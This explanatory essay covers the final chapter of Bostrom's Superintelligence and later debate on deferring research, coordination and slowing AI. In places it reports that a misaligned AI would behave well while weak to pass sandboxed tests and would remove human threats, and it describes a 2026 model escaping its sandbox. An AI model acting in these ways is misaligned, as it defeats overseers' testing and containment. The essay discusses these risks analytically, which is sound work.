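# Nick Bostrom's "children playing with a bomb" image and "philosophy with a deadline"

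## What does the last chapter of Superintelligence advise?

"Philosophy with a deadline" and the comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb both come from the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might happen if machines surpassed human intelligence. Under the first phrase, Bostrom argues that able thinkers should work on the questions that need answers before such machines arrive and leave timeless questions for later. He uses the bomb image to convey how unready people are for such machines. The roughly three pages between the two passages give practical advice on what to work on.

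Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, when Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Four of the book's terms recur throughout the debate. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest (p. 22). A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, driven by machines improving machines (p. 29). The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend and does no catastrophic harm (pp. 127–128). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential (p. 115).

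Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might care only about the digits of pi. Almost any goal gives such a machine reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. Observing the machine in a sealed test environment cannot establish that it is safe, since a machine with bad goals has good reason to behave well while it is still weak. The deadline arises because some method of control must therefore be in place before the system becomes superintelligent (p. 129).

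Most of the book's fifteen chapters set out this case and survey possible methods of control. In the academic review *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, Thorn describes the last two chapters as discussing treaties and national or international policy. That description fits chapter 14 better than chapter 15, which proposes no treaty and is mostly advice to researchers and donors about where to put their effort.

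### Whose interests count

The advice depends on a moral standpoint that Bostrom sets out in chapter 14 (p. 228). From the impersonal perspective, everyone counts equally, including people who may never exist, so a long future full of happy lives matters enormously. From the person-affecting perspective, the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides.

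The two perspectives differ on how quickly to proceed. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that turned out well could probably extend lives indefinitely. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has a reason to hurry, even at some risk (pp. 245–246). In an endnote, Bostrom illustrates this by supposing that 1% of people die each year and that the intelligence explosion carries a 20% chance of extinction. Bringing it forward by a year might then be worth raising that chance to 21%. If people wait, 99% of them live to face an 80% chance of survival, which gives an overall chance of 79.2%, compared with 79% if they hurry. From the impersonal perspective, the same trade looks terrible because it adds a percentage point to the risk of losing all future generations in order to gain a single year.

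The person-affecting case for haste could also weaken over time. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), one of Katja Grace's posts for an online reading group on the book, notes that people who hold this view should start fearing existential risk again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, because they would then have a great deal to lose.

Chapter 15 argues mainly from an impersonal standpoint. On its last page, Bostrom calls reducing existential risk the principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective" (p. 260). Much of the advice would also hold from a person-affecting standpoint, since work on the control problem helps people alive today, who gain nothing from a superintelligence that kills them. But a person-affecting reader could reject accepting long delays for the sake of safety.

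### Choosing a problem

Bostrom opens the six-page chapter (pp. 255–260) with the deadline argument, which starts from the idea that a discovery's value lies in having the result sooner than one otherwise would. He then sets out tests for choosing a problem, recommends strategic analysis and capacity-building, adds some narrower measures, and ends with the image of children playing with a bomb.

A problem worth choosing has to be important, and it has to be urgent, meaning that people need its solution before the intelligence explosion. Many problems meet both conditions but are still bad choices, because solving them would do harm. Bostrom gives the example of technical advances in AI that would hasten machine intelligence more than they would hasten methods of controlling it (p. 256). Such an advance would leave less time for the more important work on control.

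It is hard to know in advance which work is of this kind, so Bostrom recommends working on problems that are "robustly positive-value", meaning that a solution would help across a wide range of scenarios. He also wants the means to be acceptable from a wide range of moral views (pp. 256–257).

The remaining test is elasticity, which is whether one more unit of effort would get a problem solved much faster or much more fully. Encouraging kindness is important, urgent and about as safely positive as a goal can be, but Bostrom sets it aside because, without some breakthrough idea, nobody knows how to get much more of it by trying harder. World peace also fails the test, because many people already work on it against formidable obstacles and a few more would probably make little difference (p. 257).

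Sceptics could also base their strongest objection to work on AI risk on elasticity. *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the reading group's post on this chapter, reproduces an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars: it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but there was no productive way to work on it yet. His timescale now looks far too long, but his point about productive work doesn't depend on it, since a problem can be near and still too poorly understood for effort to help. A participant in the group found this partly reasonable for technical work but saw a flaw in the analogy. People would notice overpopulation on Mars, but they might not notice when safety research becomes tractable, or it might become tractable too late to be of use.

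Other participants criticized Bostrom's preference for robust projects, which departs from the usual consequentialist view that one should choose whatever does the most good in expectation. For example, one project might be certain to yield 1 unit of good, while another has a 60% chance of yielding 10 and a 40% chance of losing 5. The second project is worth 4 units on average, so choosing the safe one gives up 3 units of expected good. One commenter in *Superintelligence 29* called Bostrom's preference a case of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain odds that decision theorists usually count as a mistake.

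The same commenter supplied the best defence of robustness, which is that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own interventions and underestimate the harms. If the gamble really offers a 40% chance of gaining 8 and a 60% chance of losing 6, its expected value is slightly negative, and the person who insisted on robustness does better by declining it. The defence seems right, but the commenter also noted that Bostrom had not made it in the chapter. It turns robustness into a correction for bias, so how strongly to apply it should depend on how biased the chooser is, and someone with a good record of judging projects would need less of it. The defence also doesn't support the moral half of the requirement. The reason to prefer means that many moral views accept is that one's own view may be wrong, which is a different kind of error from misjudging a project's results.

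### Strategic analysis

Bostrom says two objectives pass all these tests. The first is strategic analysis, by which he means the search for crucial considerations. A crucial consideration is an idea that could change which outcomes or actions seem desirable, not merely how to carry them out. A well-meaning person who misses one could be like a soldier who fights bravely on the wrong side (p. 257). Bostrom cites his *Technological revolutions* (2007), a chapter in a volume on nanotechnology, for the concept.

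Bostrom (2014) explained the idea at more length in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave at All Souls College, Oxford, a few days after the book came out. He described a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out the exact bearing and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The hiker's reasoning was careful, but it all depended on the compass, and better calculation will not fix a broken compass.

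Bostrom goes on to say in the talk that, for many of the quantities that matter, people do not know whether they should want more or less. His best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, since fast hardware leaves less time to prepare and lets people build AI with less understanding of what they are doing. He could not tell whether faster or slower economic growth would be better. He also imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who makes the department run a little better by setting up a mailing list. If the main effect is to speed up AI, the secretary may have made the world slightly worse.

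Analysis has a good claim to be valuable because so much is unknown. Bostrom also thought it elastic, meaning responsive to extra effort, because hardly anyone was doing it in 2014. He wrote that the field "has been little prospected" and that insights might lie a few feet below the surface (p. 257). Analysis is also urgent, because early insight makes later work more effective. The case for elasticity weakens as more people enter the field, since they find the easiest insights first.

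A deeper difficulty comes from the talk itself. Bostrom describes "deliberation ladders", in which each new consideration reverses the verdict of the one before. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

- Yes, for its uses in medicine and clean energy.
- No, because it could produce new weapons of mass destruction.
- Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be responsible people.
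- No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only cut the time to prepare.
- Yes, because serious preparation starts only when a big project does, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
- No, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the reverse, so superintelligence should come first.

But open opposition might alienate the scientists whose cooperation one needs, and Bostrom saw no reason to think this was the last such consideration.

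If the answer keeps flipping, one more step of analysis may not leave anyone better placed to act. Bostrom admitted that he had no crisp answer. He suggested avoiding hasty and irrevocable steps, and changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to demand, since another one so often turns up. He also recommended more analysis, which is reasonable if the ladders are finite or if later steps tend to matter less than earlier ones, though neither is certain. Still, it is useful to know that one's conclusion is unstable, because that is a reason to avoid anything that cannot be undone.

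In an endnote to the chapter, Bostrom adds a further qualification that strategic information can be harmful. He refers to a model from chapter 14 in which several teams race to build superintelligence and safety precautions slow a team down (pp. 247–248). If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any. Differences in capability reduce this pressure, but knowing about them restores some of it. A team that learns it is behind cuts its precautions to catch up, and teams that learn they are level take extra risks. In the model, the race is more dangerous on average when the teams know more about their positions.

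This is a simple model, and its harmful knowledge is about who is ahead, which is much narrower than what Bostrom means by strategic analysis. Still, it somewhat weakens the claim that more insight is robustly good. Bostrom also noticed that the natural response, calling for more study of which information is dangerous, might lead to the discovery of dangerous information.

### Building capacity

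Capacity-building, the other main objective, means assembling people, money and sound habits of judgement that can be redirected as understanding improves. It is partly insurance against crucial considerations that overturn a plan. Thoughtful supporters can change course when that happens, but a group that has committed everything to the plan is in trouble.

Bostrom wanted a network of donors who give based on evidence and reasoning, know about existential risk, and can tell good ways of reducing it from bad ones (p. 258). He thought the earliest funders' character was especially important because they could shape the field's culture before people with more venal interests moved in. For the same reason, he thought it might be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who care about safety and the truth, and who would attract others like themselves.

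Good people can do little if their institutions cannot act on what they learn. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI, which is at last starting to work. Someone then discovers a crucial consideration, which is that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. The project could kill itself off like a dishonoured samurai, giving up the design and all the progress made. Or it could escape like a frightened octopus behind a cloud of "motivated skepticism", finding reasons why the new argument does not apply. Bostrom would much rather have the samurai as a developer, but concedes that it is hard to build institutions that will destroy their own work because of "uncertain allegations and speculative reasoning" (p. 258).

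The two animals make the example look more one-sided than it is. The alternative is only "a bit" safer, and the evidence for it is uncertain. An organisation that gave up its design at every such argument would have to change course again when the next one came along, and might abandon a good design for a worse one. Bostrom's preference makes most sense where wrongly scrapping a safe design wastes money and time, while wrongly keeping an unsafe one could be catastrophic. Even then, a project needs some way to tell a serious argument from a merely clever one, and the chapter doesn't offer one.

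### Particular measures

The narrower recommendations take up less than a page (pp. 258–259). Technical work on machine safety gets only part of that space, although several earlier chapters are about the control problem. Bostrom again hesitates because the work might do more harm than good. Some of what helps to control a machine would also help to make it competent, which could burn down "the AI fuse".

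Bostrom also wanted AI researchers to adopt good practices, such as sharing any progress on control and taking containment measures in experiments with strong self-improvement. He thought it was not too early for them to commit publicly to safety and to the principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. He acknowledged that such statements would not make a dangerous technology safe, but thought that people who make them may gradually come to believe them.

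Bostrom's last piece of practical advice is to use opportunities that might arise now and then to reduce some other existential risk, enhance human cognition, improve collective wisdom, or even move world politics towards greater harmony. World peace failed the elasticity test two pages earlier, but he includes it here as something to work towards if a rare opportunity appears. He then turns to the image of children playing with a bomb.

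## Which questions need answers before superintelligence arrives?

Bostrom begins the deadline argument with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about its winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't" (p. 255). He calls the remark harsh but thinks there is some truth in it.

If one person doesn't make a discovery, someone else usually will later. So the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. A few years can matter a great deal if people use the result immediately, either for a practical purpose or as a foundation for more theory. Bostrom adds that this further theory must itself be important and urgent, or the early start gains little.

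A medallist's theorem may therefore be important even though it mattered little whether the world got it in 1990 or 2010. Bostrom would also consider what else the medallist could have done with the time spent on it. He suspects that the medal sometimes goes to people who spent their lives on a problem that attracted them mainly because it was famously hard.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to his own field, philosophy. He grants that the fundamental nature of reality might be worth knowing for its own sake. But he thinks a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would be better at discovering it than today's philosophers. He suggests postponing some of the "eternal questions" and leaving them to "our hopefully more competent successors" (p. 256), so that today's thinkers can work on making such successors more likely.

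Two endnotes limit the advice (p. 304). Research can be worthwhile for reasons other than its results, such as educating or entertaining people. Bostrom also denies that everyone should leave pure mathematics or philosophy, or that these fields are especially wasteful. He suggests that "at the margin, some of the best minds" might want to move to theoretical problems where an earlier solution makes a difference. A move by a few dozen leading mathematicians and philosophers would be enough to follow his advice.

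### The arithmetic of a deadline

Bostrom gives no formulas, but two simple ones show how the argument works. The formulas and the numbers below are illustrations and not his. For a timeless question:

value of the work = yearly benefit × years gained

Suppose an answer is worth 10 units of good a year, and a mathematician finds it 5 years sooner than it would otherwise have been found. The mathematician's work is worth 50 units. If people use the answer for 1,000 years, the answer is worth 10,000 units in total, but they would have had nearly all of that anyway.

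For a question with a deadline:

value of the work = loss averted × rise in the probability of an answer in time

Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm and that an answer in time would prevent it. A researcher raises the chance of an answer in time from 40% to 40.01%. This work is worth 100 units, twice as much as the mathematician's, although it will almost certainly make no difference. If the researcher raises the chance by only a tenth as much, the work is worth 10 units, which is less than the mathematician's.

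Nobody can measure such small differences in probability, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the loss, which is enormous from the impersonal perspective. Anyone who distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes will distrust this argument. The second formula also assumes that people will use the answer once they have it.

Bostrom also claims that deferral is the best route to philosophical progress itself. A philosopher who cares only about the timeless question above gains 50 units by finding the answer 5 years early. Raising the chance that civilisation survives to find and use the answer gains a proportional share of the full 10,000 units, so the philosopher should defer only if doing so raises that chance by more than half a percentage point, which hardly any individual could hope to do. But if people would use the answer for a million years, the required increase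 falls to five in a million. The claim is therefore plausible only for someone who expects a very long future.

### Two tests from mathematics

According to the Kakeya conjecture, a shape that contains a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space it sits in, even though it can have zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in February 2025. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

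The human proof is one of the most admired of the decade, but it came about 20 months before the AI proof. On the first formula, its value is therefore only that of having the three-dimensional result 20 months earlier, plus whatever urgent work people built on it in that time.

The 20-month figure is right only if the AI proof would have come in October 2026 without the human one. Mathematicians had long treated Kakeya as the lowest rung of a ladder with local smoothing at the top, and methods from a lower rung often help on a higher one. AI models also learn from published mathematics. If the AI proof would have taken a year longer without Wang and Zahl's ideas, their work brought the three-dimensional case forward by 32 months and everything else that follows from local smoothing by 12. To find out whether the AI proof depended on their work, someone would have to trace which ideas it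 uses and where they came from.

The same point limits how much research we can leave to more competent successors. If every mathematician had stopped work in 2014, AI models would have had less to learn from, and those successors might have arrived later or been less competent. Bostrom's advice avoids this problem because he asks, in an endnote, for only some people to move to more urgent work.

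The Riemann hypothesis fits Bostrom's argument better. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. AI proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a proof made with Anthropic's AI model Claude but put off discussing it until the following week. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If a mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 2016, the world would have had a proof ten years earlier. That would have helped less than it seems, because many mathematicians were already proving theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis was true.

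The world therefore lost little if someone gave up on the hypothesis in 2014 to work on the control problem. Deferring this problem worked, even before anyone built a superintelligence, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2014. If AI had taken until 2100 to prove the hypothesis, an early human proof would have brought the result forward by many more years.

### Can mathematics wait, and can mathematicians switch?

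Some of the book's first readers disliked the Fields Medal remark. Their best objection was that mathematics contributes to almost every other science and gives people new concepts to think with. One of them imagined a full account of suffering that would let people work out how much any physical system suffers. It would probably consist of formulas about mathematical objects that nobody has invented yet. If so, working on the philosophy before the mathematics exists is a waste of effort.

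Bostrom's argument allows for this, since it counts a result as valuable when urgent work depends on it, but it is hard to know in advance which results those are. Alan Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic and became a foundation of computer science. Number theorists, however, worked for centuries before cryptographers made much use of their results, and help that slow would miss the deadline. The objection is a good reason to keep a lot of pure mathematics going, but a weaker reason for any particular mathematician to stay unless their own work has some visible connection to an urgent problem.

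Another reader thought Bostrom had assumed that talent is interchangeable. A brilliant geometer may be mediocre at AI safety, where the problems are often badly defined, and may also be less motivated. This seems true of many people. If so, the rise in probability in the second formula is close to zero for them, and they should carry on with geometry. But Bostrom compares the medallist's theorem with what the same person could have done elsewhere, so the objection reduces the number of people his advice applies to without refuting his reasoning.

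### Will the successors be good at philosophy?

Mathematics is easier to leave to AI than philosophy because a computer can check a proof, while philosophy has no comparable check. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, raises a more serious objection based on this difference. He argues that leaving philosophy to AI makes sense only if the AI will be good at it, and people may be unable to tell whether it is.

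Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. In philosophy, a persuasive bad argument can earn the same reward as a sound one. Using experts as judges doesn't help much, because philosophers who have read the same papers still reach opposite conclusions. Dai thinks developers don't know what to train for because they lack a metaphilosophy, an account of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct.

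Mistakes on these questions could also be permanent, whereas a government can usually reverse a bad economic policy. Dai worries that people will use new technology to permanently lock in their present religious or political values, perhaps to prove their loyalty, or that AI systems built to persuade will talk people into values they would have rejected on reflection. If AI speeds up technology more than philosophy, people will face such choices before they have had time to think them through.

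One critic expects AI to become competent at philosophy by default, because models absorb the philosophical literature and human feedback can improve them further. If they were still bad at philosophy, people would notice and refuse to hand them important decisions, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic also thinks the problem isn't specific to philosophy. On any subject, training can reward advice that merely looks good, so the critic wants researchers to work on that general problem.

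The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of this reply, since a bad philosophical argument may convince people for centuries without failing at a definite step, as a bad proof does. The point about the general problem is better. If researchers learned to train AI systems to be honest, those systems would at least not argue for conclusions they had no confidence in. But honest systems could still be wrong. Philosophers have sincerely disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, so most of them must have been mistaken about something.

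A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety gave Dai a different answer, that AI systems should be assistants with no philosophical agenda of their own. They could set out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this and make errors that later philosophers have to find. The philosopher also doubted that people could settle the questions before superintelligence arrives. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, hoping to bring moral philosophers to agreement, and persuaded few of them. In population ethics, proofs show that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication.

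Dai agreed that the questions are hard but drew the opposite conclusion, that their difficulty is a reason to slow AI down. The map grows exponentially with each round of objections and replies. Somebody has to choose which branches are worth following, and that takes the same judgement whose quality is in doubt. People faced with more arguments than they could read would be tempted to let the AI decide.

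*Superintelligence* gives Dai some support. In chapter 13, Bostrom describes an AI whose starting assumptions give zero probability to an infinite universe, so no amount of astronomical evidence could convince it otherwise (pp. 224–225). He thinks the risk of an irreversible mistake is greater in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A machine that gives in to blackmail might see the advantage of a different policy only after it has received a credible threat (p. 227). These questions are abstract, but the builders have to answer them well enough before they turn the machine on.

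Bostrom hoped that "well enough" would be fairly easy to reach, because a machine with sound fundamentals would gradually correct its remaining errors. This is probably his main disagreement with Dai. Most of philosophy can wait if a slightly wrong start tends to correct itself, but much less of it can if the errors grow.

### How well AI judges open-ended work

Some recent tests bear on this indirectly by measuring how well AI models judge research ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and includes only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart and judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's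 Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. Because the test has so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did no better. Both performed near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

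The researchers' low agreement with each other is also worrying. Baig and colleagues estimate that they agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and removing close calls raised it to 77%. Human experts are therefore an unreliable standard for a developer who wants to train good judgement into a model by copying them. A model could also lose points for disagreeing with the researchers when they are wrong. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

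AI does much better when it can measure its results. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks already existed for many such failures, so the agents could try a method and see whether the score improved.

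It is less clear which part of open-ended research gives AI trouble. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the opposite. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers in the same areas later published. The models were reasonably good at finding the directions that people pursued, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

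None of these tests is about philosophy, and models may improve quickly. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. For now, though, the evidence favours Dai over the view that competence comes by default. AI can now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the models that took the TASTE test were poor at choosing between two research plans, and philosophy is more like choosing between plans than proving conjectures.

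### What can be left to an aligned superintelligence

Some questions cannot wait for the successors, even if they turn out to be competent and do what their makers intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to sort the challenges that people can leave to an aligned superintelligence from those they can't.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work can be deferred in many cases. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until that happens, which is the same reasoning Bostrom applied to the Fields medallist. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

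Other challenges come too early to leave to superintelligence. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then control any later superintelligence, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Some bargains are possible only while the winner is unknown, because a winner no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

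Several of the questions that can't wait are philosophical. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident must the AI be that it is before refusing? Political philosophers have argued about similar conflicts for centuries without having to settle them, but a developer has to choose an answer when writing the AI's instructions. Lawmakers may also have to decide how to treat digital minds before anyone knows which of them, if any, are conscious, and early laws could last a long time.

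MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful than Dai about AI as a philosophical adviser. They think it could match or surpass people at reasoning about ethics and strategy, but they worry that leaders will ignore its good advice. Among other things, they suggest starting early to make AI tools trustworthy and get officials used to them. If Dai is right, that could backfire, because officials who had learned to trust the tools would also follow them when their philosophical reasoning was bad.

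MacAskill and Moorhouse also put many of the deadlines earlier than Bostrom, who asked which solutions people need before the intelligence explosion. They point out that countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and they expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, so anyone who wants to influence the next one may have to do so well before a superintelligence exists.

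## What does the comparison with children and a bomb claim, and is it apt?

Bostrom ends the book with how people should feel about the work ahead (pp. 259–260). Bostrom writes that, faced with the prospect of an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The comparison is about conduct more than intelligence. People are acquiring a power that they are too immature to handle, and Bostrom expects them to remain unready for a long time. In the image, the children don't know when the bomb will go off, but they can hear a faint ticking if they hold it to their ears.

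A sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and tell an adult. Bostrom argues that none of these steps would work. There are many children, each with a separate trigger, and "some little idiot" is bound to press one just to see what happens. Leaving the room is useless because the blast would reach everywhere. And there is no adult, which presumably means that no authority is both wise enough to know what to do and strong enough to take the bomb away.

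Excitement is therefore out of place, and fear would be more fitting, but Bostrom prefers a "bitter determination" to be as competent as possible, as if preparing for a difficult exam. Bostrom also warns against fanaticism, partly because the explosion might be many decades away and partly because people need to stay sane, decent and good-humoured while they work on it. The first reason weakens if the explosion is near, but the second still holds, because frightened people who have abandoned ordinary decency are unlikely to handle a bomb well.

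The image combines a ticking bomb, whose timer will set it off whatever the children do, with a bomb that explodes only if somebody presses a trigger. AI is closer to the second kind, because progress comes from people's work and would end if they stopped, so a lot depends on whether they can stop.

### What many triggers do to the odds

Suppose that n developers each have a yearly chance p of setting off the bomb, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, which gives:

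chance that somebody does = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the real value of p, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Developers | Yearly chance if p = 1% | Average wait if p = 1% | Yearly chance if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 25 years | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 years | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 years | 9.5% |

Bostrom's pessimism looks right if there are a hundred developers, even if each is careful, but overdone if there are only four, at least over a decade or so. Making every developer ten times more careful also reduces the risk a great deal, though never to zero.

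Coordination can reduce the total risk. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of setting off the bomb in a given year, the total risk is 9.6%. If they instead bind themselves to one joint decision that has a 1% chance of going wrong each year, the risk falls to 1%. It also falls to 1% if nine of them stop and the tenth carries on as before. But if the tenth is reckless and has a 50% chance of setting off the bomb, the other nine only reduce the total risk from 54% to 50% by stopping. Much of the argument about slowing down is about which of these cases the world is in.

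The formula also assumes that each party acts independently, but AI developers watch each other closely. One company's release can push the others to hurry, and its public commitment can make it easier for them to follow.

Even restraint that eventually fails has some value because it gives people more time to prepare. In chapter 14, Bostrom compares the transition to superintelligence to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger (p. 234). The danger depends on how well prepared people are when they cross. He thought a ten-year delay would add little risk from other catastrophes and could leave people much better prepared.

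### The trigger-puller may mean well

The calculation doesn't depend on anyone being an idiot. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the others. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the step's value.

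Suppose a project would do 1 unit of harm. Each developer independently estimates its value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single developer mistakenly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is careless or selfish.

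Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares the unilateralist's curse with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* cites the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. It suggests that members of a group talk to each other before acting, decide together, or adopt a norm of deferring to the rest.

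Bostrom and his co-authors favour a "principle of conformity" that discourages acting alone. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. Dissidents and mavericks have often been right when most of their contemporaries disapproved. This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule, but most of them could have been wrong without ending the world. The case for conformity is much stronger when a mistake is irreversible.

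The curse also threatens any agreement to slow down, since one developer can spoil it by leaving. The first to leave will probably be whichever developer thinks the danger is smallest. The curse also supports Bostrom's warning about fanaticism, because someone convinced that only they can save the world is likely to act alone.

### Can the children put the bomb down?

Bostrom calls the chance that all the children will put the bomb down "almost negligible". He is more hopeful in Chapter 14, where he discusses the claim that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it anyway. He notes that scientists almost never use this argument to turn down extra funding (p. 229). Even if every possible technology is eventually built, he adds, it still matters when, by whom and in what circumstances.

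*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) goes further and argues that restraint is ordinary. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, although it might bring a competitive advantage and no worldwide agreement explicitly forbids it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

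Grace also thinks that people imagine coordination as something like world government when it is often much simpler. For example, the whole world avoids eating sand because everyone knows it is a bad idea. If unaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too, and they understand this, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand.

That condition is hard to meet. People have no reason to eat sand, but a developer may hope to get rich or cure cancer by building AI, and may honestly believe that its own system is safe. In many of Grace's examples, one exception also does limited harm. A scientist in China edited the genes of human babies and went to prison, and the rest of the world carried on as before. With Bostrom's bomb, a single exception would be a disaster. Grace has shown that restraint can delay a technology for decades, which is valuable, but not that restraint can hold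 every time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to take the triggers away from the children. They propose an international ban on work towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw research that makes AI training more efficient, and would accept military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort. In Bostrom's image, this amounts to appointing an adult, and it would work only if the major powers agreed to fill that role together.

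### What developers have done so far

Events in 2026 partly tested Bostrom's claim. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A month later, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on limits and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders at the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

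Bostrom would probably not have predicted this. But agreeing that everyone should slow down is easy, and none of the companies put the bomb down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. In December, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, described three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above anything the company had released. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November, so its pause seems to have been short.

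Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages the race by taking part in it, even if it also encourages better safety practices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks governments should set the pace because a company winning the race has too much to gain from writing the rules. Both points fit the image, since a child enjoying the game is a poor judge of when it should end. But governments have their own reasons to hurry. ABC News reports in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, which is the same problem as the reckless tenth developer.

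The companies have at least begun to discuss what a limit would measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

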